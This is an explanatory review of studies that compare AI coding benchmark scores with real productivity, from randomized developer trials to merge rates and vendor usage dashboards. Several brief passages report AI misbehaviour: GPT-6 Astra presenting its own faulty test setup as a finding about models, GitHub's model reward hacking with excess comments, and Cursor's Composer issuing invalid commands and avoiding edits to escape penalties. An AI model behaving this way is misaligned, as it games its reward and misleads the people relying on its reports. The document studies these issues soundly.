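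*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items on a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee doing the same task. A person may still have more than a third of the work left to do, because the models may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled readers on the main point of its report.

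According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task if an employee had submitted it. But they had already removed the task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try and Epoch now partly automates it. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test hard, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work models can handle.

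Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's index score as 174, a record at the time. A manager at Epoch choosing between the two models on the index alone would have had an even chance of picking the one that scored 17 points lower on the actual work.

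Those 17 points come from a small set of tasks at one organisation, so they are weak evidence about which model is better elsewhere. In the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. An index that averages many benchmarks can hide such differences.

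The rates are far lower when AI work is compared with a paid professional's finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects including architecture, video and web apps. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared, though the newer models also had better supporting software.

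### What an expert's verdict measures

The maintainers rejected 32% of the human fixes, even though someone had once judged each one good enough to merge. Much of this disagreement was about finishing touches, since the maintainers put the average human fix about 90% of the way to something they would merge and rated around 85% of the fixes at 80% or more.

METR's design can't separate the effect of a strict maintainer from that of a strict project, because Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each and the two scikit-learn reviewers looked at different changes. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest figure may reflect the project's standards or its one reviewer's taste. All three gaps are in the same direction, which is reassuring, but an average over four maintainers could shift noticeably with a different four.

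An accept-or-reject verdict, like the all-or-nothing test score, treats a nearly finished change the same as a useless one. METR tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to merging. This reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the original gap came from changes that were close to acceptable.

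This helps explain why METR's results differ so much from those of Dibia and colleagues, whose engineers found 97% of passing code at least somewhat useful. Those engineers rated short functions as a starting point, while METR's maintainers decided whether a change could go into a project as it was. Code can easily be a useful starting point without being ready to merge. Suppose a maintainer would need an hour to write a fix, but spends ten minutes reviewing an agent's version and fifteen repairing it. The agent has saved 35 minutes, even though its change counts as a rejection. If the fault is hard to find and the review takes an hour, the change also counts as a rejection, but the maintainer has lost time.

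Such studies are rare mainly because an expert has to read every new answer. Hong and colleagues say that their evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* still argues for much more subjective grading of realistic tasks, because benchmarks all seem to run into the same bottlenecks. Using models as judges would be cheaper, but Hong and colleagues found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

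The experts' standards can also change. METR points out that open-source projects may revise what they accept as agents write and review more of their code. Maintainers who expect an agent to make the next change may care less about readability, while those who receive many AI submissions may become stricter. An acceptance rate from 2026 would then not be comparable to one from 2028. Asking the later reviewers to judge a new sample of human-written changes would correct for some of this, which is another reason to keep a human baseline.

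Maintainers apply a stricter standard than some users need. Many people rely on scikit-learn, and strangers will change its code for years, so a contribution that ignores the project's conventions makes it harder to maintain. Someone who wants a script to rename 300 photographs will run it once and delete it, and wouldn't care about most of a maintainer's objections to its quality. Even within one organisation, the standard varies with the job. In Hong's November test, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor on a data-centre analysis, but not the level it expects of an employee.

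Rejections for broken code or a missing fix matter to nearly everyone, and may matter most to users who can't read code, because they can't find the fault themselves. For these users, the share of passing changes with such faults is a better guide than the overall acceptance rate. For professional developers, much depends on how long review and repairs take, which neither test scores nor merge decisions measure. METR suggests that the gap it found makes it slightly less surprising that experienced developers in its early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

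## Experiments with people working alongside an assistant

Researchers can measure how long review and repairs take by timing people as they work with an assistant. If they assign assistants at random, the groups should be similar on average at the start, so a clear difference in speed probably comes from the assistant. This is harder to establish from usage records, because the most skilled programmers may also choose the best tools.

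Most trials compare people working with an AI assistant to people working without one. They can show that an assistant helps, but not whether one with a higher benchmark score would help more. Suppose programmers save a quarter of their time with an assistant that passes 40% of HumanEval. An assistant that passes 80% might save them half their time, or the same quarter. To find out, researchers have to give some people the stronger model and others the weaker one.

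### RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve earlier studies of programmers working with AI, each of which tested a single model. Its own study tested seven models and included a control group that had none. Three models supplied autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types: the open models CodeLlama-7b and CodeLlama-34b, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and a version of GPT-3.5. The other four, chat versions of the same three plus GPT-4o, answered questions in a chat window.

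The researchers recruited 263 people through university mailing lists and social media, then excluded anyone who finished no tasks or stopped coding for 15 minutes, which left 243. Each person had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as possible from one of five sets, drawn from a pool of 17 tasks. Some tasks were puzzles from HumanEval, some involved reorganising tables of data, and others involved changing or completing existing code. A task counted as finished once the code passed hidden tests, so functional correctness still defined success, but the study measured how long people took to achieve it. The assistant couldn't see the task description, so participants had to explain what they wanted, as they would at work.

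People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table gives results for the three models that the study offered in both forms.

| Model | Change in time per task, against no model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
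| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Only the time difference for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. No group finished significantly more tasks than the control group, but people finished fewer than four tasks on average, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

Models with higher benchmark scores generally saved users more time, but not in proportion to their scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher in relative terms on HumanEval than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may bring no practical benefit.

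Some levelling off is to be expected, because a person still has to read the task, explain it and check the result. If this takes 150 of the 400 seconds, even a perfect model that answers instantly can't save more than 250.

However, the study is weak evidence that the levelling off had already begun. If CodeLlama-34b's true advantage over CodeLlama-7b was 2.8%, the bottom of its interval, simple proportion would predict a further gain of about 12.5% for GPT-3.5, which is well inside the second interval. The groups with a model had only about 25 to 35 people each, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers added the GPT-4o group later, when the model came out, so participants weren't randomly assigned to it. About 80% of participants were students, and all the models are now very old.

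Having a model reduced the time people spent on data tasks by 26.3% and on changes to existing code by 17.1%, but increased the time they spent on algorithm puzzles by 11.4%. The puzzles came from HumanEval, so the models seem to have helped least with the kind of problem the benchmark tests. This may be partly because the researchers made sure that no model could solve all 17 tasks perfectly.

Few companies can run a timed trial for every new model, but they can easily count how often users accept its suggestions. In this study, that count was a poor guide to how much time a model saved. People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. The difference in acceptance between these two models could be chance, but the gap between CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was significant, even though the two saved similar amounts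 of time.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons. Many complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. A better guide was whether an accepted suggestion was still in the code up to a minute later. By this measure, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b did better than CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. Acceptance records a user's first reaction, and so do preference votes between two answers shown side by side.

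### Stronger and weaker models in professional work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) varied the model on a larger scale, though mostly outside programming. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with one of 13 models or with none. Tasks included correcting a junior analyst's report and comparing contracts from suppliers, and a typical one took 26 minutes. Each task paid $15, or $30 if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

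The main result is that task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress, measured by release date. But the calculation includes the people who had no AI and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. It therefore mixes the effect of having AI at all with the effect of having a newer model. If every model, old or new, cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, a straight line fitted through the group without AI at month zero and the models at later months would still slope downwards.

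Merali also compares AI users with one another, ordering their models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% less to 6% more. The 8% figure therefore greatly overstates the trial's evidence that better models make people faster. Even compared with people working without AI, AI users saved an average of only 143 seconds per task, with a standard error of 116. The paper's most striking figure, an 81% rise in earnings per minute, is an average of individual pay rates, so a few very fast finishers can raise it a lot.

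The results on quality are clearer. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had models produce answers alone, and graders marked them by the same standard. The models' average grade rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. They improved on the weaker models' answers, but those using the strongest models handed in worse answers than the models produced alone.

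The estimated change in quality for people with AI was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute. The 95% interval reaches only about +0.27, well short of the 0.51 for models alone, so the result is more than a failure to detect an effect in a small sample. A buyer relying only on the models' own grades would have expected a large improvement in the finished work that did not occur.

Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. The pay may have encouraged this, since a 7 earned no more than a 5. Participants may also have given the model only part of the task, or failed to recognise that its answer was better than their own.

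Quality did improve in an earlier translation trial. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or a control group. A tenfold increase in model compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by two METR researchers, tested much newer models. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A stronger model has much more opportunity to help with an eight-hour problem than with a six-minute one, so the small differences in RealHumanEval may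 not apply to longer work. But the pilot used only one task and measured the result by the script's running time, which is itself an automatic score.

Researchers can also compare models in everyday work, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) does using a natural experiment from June 2026.

### AI against no AI

The largest trials of coding assistants did not vary the model. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials, run in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a random group early access to GitHub Copilot. Those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

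The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at an unnamed manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Low take-up was one reason for the imprecision. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. The estimates therefore describe developers who tried Copilot because they were offered access, and other developers might gain more or less.

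A developer can open more pull requests without doing more work by splitting one change into three. Cui and colleagues argue that the usual size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, and they also looked for signs of falling quality. The share of reviewers who approved a change rose by about 10% in relative terms at Microsoft, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

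Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) avoided the counting problem in *How much does AI impact development speed?* by timing 96 Google engineers on the same complex task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, though this estimate also has a wide confidence interval.

Both studies are evidence that assistants of their time were useful, but not that a higher HumanEval score would have made them more useful.

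### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR's trial also compared working with and without AI, but its tasks were much closer to ordinary work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

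The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took about two hours on average, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Because developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't seem more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

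The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

Allowing AI increased the time a task took by an estimated 19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes when AI was allowed. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

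Nobody expected a slowdown, and the developers didn't notice one.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

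The slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew well, where they presumably needed less help. Developers also said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to test each one separately. They add that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

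The trial shows that a model can do well on benchmarks without making experts faster on their own projects, though it didn't compare models. In early tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but they left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style, and somebody would then have to fix that.

### Why people misjudge the effect on their speed

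METR (2025) describes "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust summary of the trial than "AI slows down developers". Even so, the evidence comes from only 16 people, and when METR (2026) reviewed the research, it knew of no other study that had measured both perceived and actual speed in the same developers.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their mistake was specifically about how AI would change that time.

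One possible reason is that AI makes the work easier. Some developers said using it took less effort, and many went on using Cursor after the trial. If an easy two hours feels shorter than a hard hour and a half, a developer could sincerely report saving time without having saved any. The assistant might still be worth having, because users also value easier work.

Another study doesn't fit this explanation so well. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Both times, the engineers generally said AI had made them more productive. But their experience of the work was getting worse, especially their concentration and the mental effort required. They may have felt productive because code appeared quickly, even if directing and correcting the AI was tiring. The study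 didn't measure their speed, so it can't show whether they were right.

How fast users feel they are working is another proxy for evaluating an assistant. Users care about that feeling, but in METR's trial, developers believed the assistant had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the trial no longer reliably measures AI's effect, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

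The trial collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers. According to METR (2026), the ten who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result alone rules out zero effect, but METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are too low.

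The estimates are probably too low because developers chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose AI would save 60% of the time on five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and no time on the rest, an average saving of 30%. If the developer leaves out three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 17%.

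Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Timing was less accurate because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

The 2025 result is still valid as a measurement of those developers with the tools of that time, but after the follow-up it no longer supports a general claim that AI slows experts down. The follow-up doesn't establish how large the current speed-up is.

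### What short, assigned tasks leave out

Assigned tasks prevent this kind of selection because everyone gets the same work. But participants usually know exactly what to do and never see the code again. In RealHumanEval, the sixty-line digit counter would count as a complete success if someone produced it quickly, however much time a colleague had to spend on it later. Mozannar and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures don't cover insecure code, or whether programmers come to rely too much on an assistant and lose skills.

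Work that people choose for themselves includes more of these costs, but AI can change what they choose. In METR's early 2026 survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. These are self-reports, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the difference is plausible. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in twenty minutes that would otherwise have taken a day, but without AI the researcher might not have built it at all. Timing that task would show a very large saving even though the chart had little value.

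Measuring only speed can also miss changes in quality. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the finished code, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they had used AI. A fair comparison would have to measure both time and quality, as Merali did with graders, and ideally check the code again months later.

METR is considering several other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

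Giving the control group an older model may be a better solution. Developers who won't work without AI might accept that, so fewer would drop out. Such a trial can't measure the total benefit of AI, but it can test whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps developers more.

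## Records and surveys from everyday use

In June 2026, a US export control directive accidentally created something close to such a trial. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the directive banned access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points below Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Yining Hua used public GitHub records to check whether Fable 5 had helped these developers finish more work.

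### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to a pull request naming the model used. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and a comparison group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 around the same time and apparently never used Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests that anyone, including the author, merged within seven days. Fable 5's name appeared on 82% of the first group's pull requests while the model was available, and on fewer than 1% during the ban.

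A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a holiday or a software fault might lower everybody's merge rate in the same weeks. Hua therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group. Suppose the Fable 5 users' merge rate falls from 94% to 91% when they lose the model, while the Opus 4.8 users' rate falls from 92% to 90% over the same days. Both groups lost two points, so only the remaining point counts as the effect of losing Fable 5:

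(94 − 91) − (92 − 90) = 1

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Hua's full calculation also compares each developer with their own record, adjusts for differences between calendar days, and averages the effects of losing the model and getting it back.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so there may have been no effect. As a check, Hua compared the ban with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out, when neither group had the model, so the difference should have been about zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger than the effect the study was trying to detect. Ordinary drift between the groups could therefore hide a small benefit or look like one.

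After the ban, only 27% of pull requests from developers with access to Fable 5 named it, perhaps partly because subscribers could at first use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. Hua estimates that Fable 5 raised the merge rate of the pull requests that used it by 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0). But these developers already had a merge rate of about 92% during the ban, so even a perfect model could have added only eight points. On their own, the data from the ban can't rule out that Fable 5 made the difference for nearly every pull request that would otherwise not have been merged.

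### Five ordinary upgrades

Ordinary upgrades provide more precise evidence. Hua compared the merge rates of 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after they moved to a newly released Claude model.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, in points | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
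| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five combined | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

These developers chose when to switch, so the comparison is weaker as an experiment. A fault in Claude Code may also have held back the first upgrade in the table. The merge rate also fell slightly among developers who stayed on another model. Subtracting that fall gives a change of −1.1 points, with a wider interval of −3.1 to +0.9. Even so, an average gain of more than about one point looks unlikely.

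In Hua's data, developers who switched also merged 2.4% more pull requests each week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. The paper's title is too strong, because the data are compatible with an increase of about 10%.

The results of automated checks are harder to dismiss, because a better model had plenty of room to improve them. Projects run tests and other checks on most pull requests, and about 19% of the pull requests with checks had at least one failure. After the upgrades, this share changed by only +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0).

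### Why merges can miss a better model's value

The merge rate had very little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, and 84% of these developers merged all of theirs in that time.

In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that the authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from any other account. Pull requests were typically merged less than half an hour after they were opened. These merges therefore show mainly that the author thought the work was finished, which is a far easier standard to meet than the blind review in which METR's maintainers rejected most passing changes. Whoever submitted the sixty-line digit counter might well merge it without a second look. If a new model writes tidier code, its users may merge it just as they would have merged untidy code.

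Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. In an Anthropic survey that Hua cites, more than half of 132 engineers and researchers said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. If people use an agent only for simple fixes, their use won't reveal whether the model can also solve the hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

Merge rates can fall when a better model leads people to try harder tasks. A developer might give the old model 20 easy tasks and merge 19 of the results. With the new model, the developer might replace five of the easy tasks with hard ones, then merge all 15 easy changes and three of the hard ones. The merge rate would drop from 95% to 90%, even though the three hard changes might have taken a week to write by hand. Hua looked for signs of a shift to harder tasks in the length of descriptions, the number of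 files they mentioned and the share of new features, and found none. These are rough measures of difficulty, but the result makes it less likely that harder work hid a large improvement.

Merges also don't show how much effort the developer spent. GitHub records when a developer opens a pull request, not when the work began, so a fix that took one instruction looks the same as one that took six instructions and most of an afternoon. A stronger model could therefore save hours of correction without increasing the number of merges.

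The sample may also be unusual. Hua found the pull requests by looking for descriptions that name the model, and only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests have one. However, Hua's checks suggest that the sample's merge rates are fairly typical.

For these reasons, the study can't show that the better models added no value, only that a gain of 5 to 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro can come with no visible change in how much code developers choose to merge. Buyers can't count on eleven more points on the benchmark to mean eleven more finished changes in every hundred. But this isn't evidence of a Goodhart effect, because an easy workload would produce the same result even if the benchmark measured ability perfectly.

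### Ranking models by merge rate

Other researchers have ranked coding agents by their merge rates on real work. Hua tested this approach by collecting pull requests on seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026. Developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, so the weaker model would have ranked first. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

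The ranking also depended on the day. Fable 5 was 2.9 points ahead on 10 June and 4.2 points behind on 8 July. Much of the variation in how often code is merged comes from differences between developers, including the practices of the projects they work on, so a simple ranking mostly reflects differences between the people who chose each model.

### Acceptance and retention

Companies that sell assistants can see much more than public merge records show, because their products log what users do with each suggestion. One common measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. Another is retention, how much of the accepted code remains some time later.

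Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), all GitHub employees, compared such logs with survey answers from 2,047 users of an early version of GitHub Copilot in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. Over four weeks, the average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, an average of 46% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged, and 76% were either unchanged or had edits amounting to less than a third of the text.

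The survey asked how much users agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Of all the measures, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the average answer, at 0.24, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted code that was still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero with it.

This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who had expected retention to be the better measure. They suggest that a rough draft can help a programmer more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. The engineers in Dibia and colleagues' study similarly saw value in code that needed a small repair. However, the survey measured how productive people felt, and the developers in METR's trial felt faster when they were slower. Retention might be a better guide to time saved, as it was in RealHumanEval.

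Acceptance also depends on the developer. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot's American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours, mainly because different people were coding at those times. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tend to come from developers who have accepted a larger share in the past. A company's acceptance rate can therefore rise because new staff have different habits, even if the model stays the same.

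### When usage logs become targets

Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 against optimising for acceptance alone. Their example was an assistant that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the second half only after the user accepts the first. Suppose the user previously accepted three of ten suggestions. With the suggestions split, the user accepts six of thirteen halves, and the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46%. The user gets the same code but has to press the accept key twice as often.

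GitHub later described a milder version of this problem in its own product. According to *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. A newer model raised this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The account comes close to documenting a Goodhart effect, but GitHub gives no figures showing that users got less value as acceptance rose.

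During training, an early version of GitHub's newer model wrote overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments. A count of retained characters might not have revealed the problem, because users have little reason to delete a harmless comment.

GitHub begins its evaluations by running tests, then has a language model score the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, because test results are "not always aligned with developer preferences." Before release, its own developers try the model in their work, and the company compares versions by giving them to randomly chosen groups of customers.

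Cursor trains its Composer model directly on customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company gives no margins of error for these small changes.

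Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers changed the reward in both cases.

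Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. The second claim is true by definition, but the main difficulty is finding a reward that does capture what users want. Whether users keep an edit is a reasonable signal of its value only when somebody can notice what is wrong with it. An edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for years, and a user who can't read code may keep nearly everything that seems to run.

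### What companies show their customers

Vendors also offer these measures to managers who want to know whether an assistant is worth its price. Anthropic's dashboard for Claude Code shows the acceptance rate, the number of accepted lines of code, and the number of merged pull requests that contain at least one line written with Claude Code. The count of accepted lines includes lines that developers later delete. Anthropic recommends using the contribution figures to "demonstrate ROI" (return on investment), which assumes that the return is positive.

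Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* calls pull requests an incomplete measure but "a close proxy" for what engineering teams care about. It reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% at Anthropic as more of its staff used Claude Code. There was no comparison group, and new staff, new projects or smaller pull requests could also have raised the figure. Anthropic says its metrics understate Claude Code's impact because they count only code it can confidently attribute to the tool. That count may be a cautious estimate of how much code Claude wrote, but it can't show how much of that work people would have done anyway.

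GitHub's *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (2026) announced that customers could track how many pull requests they merged and how long merging took. GitHub also offers an "adoption multiplier", which is the average number of pull requests merged by engaged Copilot users divided by the average for passive users. In GitHub's example, engaged users merge 20 a month and passive users merge 10, so the multiplier is 2.

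The multiplier would also be 2 if Copilot had no effect and the engaged users already merged 20 a month. This is quite likely, because someone who writes code all day has more occasion to use Copilot than a manager who codes occasionally. GitHub presents the figure as the "potential lift" from becoming a more engaged user, but GitHub would need a comparison like Hua's, or a randomised trial, to support that interpretation.

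Cursor reports a different figure, the AI share of committed code, which its *Usage Analytics* page defines as the percentage of changed lines that its product generated. This measures how much people use the product, and it would be high even for a team that fills its project with needlessly long generated code, such as sixty-line functions that count digits.

All three companies sell the product they are measuring, and they mostly count activity, which almost always rises with use. The figures can still be accurate, and a steep fall in acceptance after an update would be a useful warning. But putting the figures on a dashboard can also make them targets. Anthropic's dashboard includes a leaderboard of the ten users who contribute the most, which gives employees a reason to inflate their own counts.

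### Satisfied users and modest savings

Surveys can cover things that logs don't record, though they depend on people's memory and judgement. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed engineers at the bank BNY Mellon, where some of the researchers work. Of the 2,898 engineers who answered at least one of two questions about GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

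The correlation between engineers' satisfaction with Copilot and the time they reported saving was only 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied even though they reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while over 100 were neutral or dissatisfied even though they reported saving more than two hours. A manager could therefore consider Copilot a great success based on satisfaction alone, or cancel it based on time saved alone.

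Neither answer measures speed, and people who like Copilot may have been more willing to respond. The survey is better evidence that satisfaction differs from perceived time savings, since the same people gave both answers.

Interviews with 11 of the bank's developers and managers suggest what else affects their view. *Beyond the Commit* groups their answers into six factors:

- self-sufficiency, or needing less help from colleagues and websites
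- frustration and mental effort
- the speed and quality of finished tasks
- the ease of reviewing colleagues' code
- technical expertise
- a sense of ownership of the work

Functional correctness bears most directly on the third factor. One developer no longer visited the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow when upgrading 30 or 40 software libraries, which is convenient even if the upgrade takes just as long. Another had to ask Copilot the same thing four or five times to get a correct answer. A third pointed out that someone who wrote most of the code knows where to look when it breaks, so an assistant that helps finish a task sooner could also make the next emergency last longer.

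The balance also varied with the task. Interviewees found Copilot helpful for writing tests and documentation, and one said a day's work of this kind now took an hour. They found it much less helpful for reorganising old code, where most of the work is understanding what to change. A single satisfaction score averages over both kinds of task, so it doesn't show this difference.

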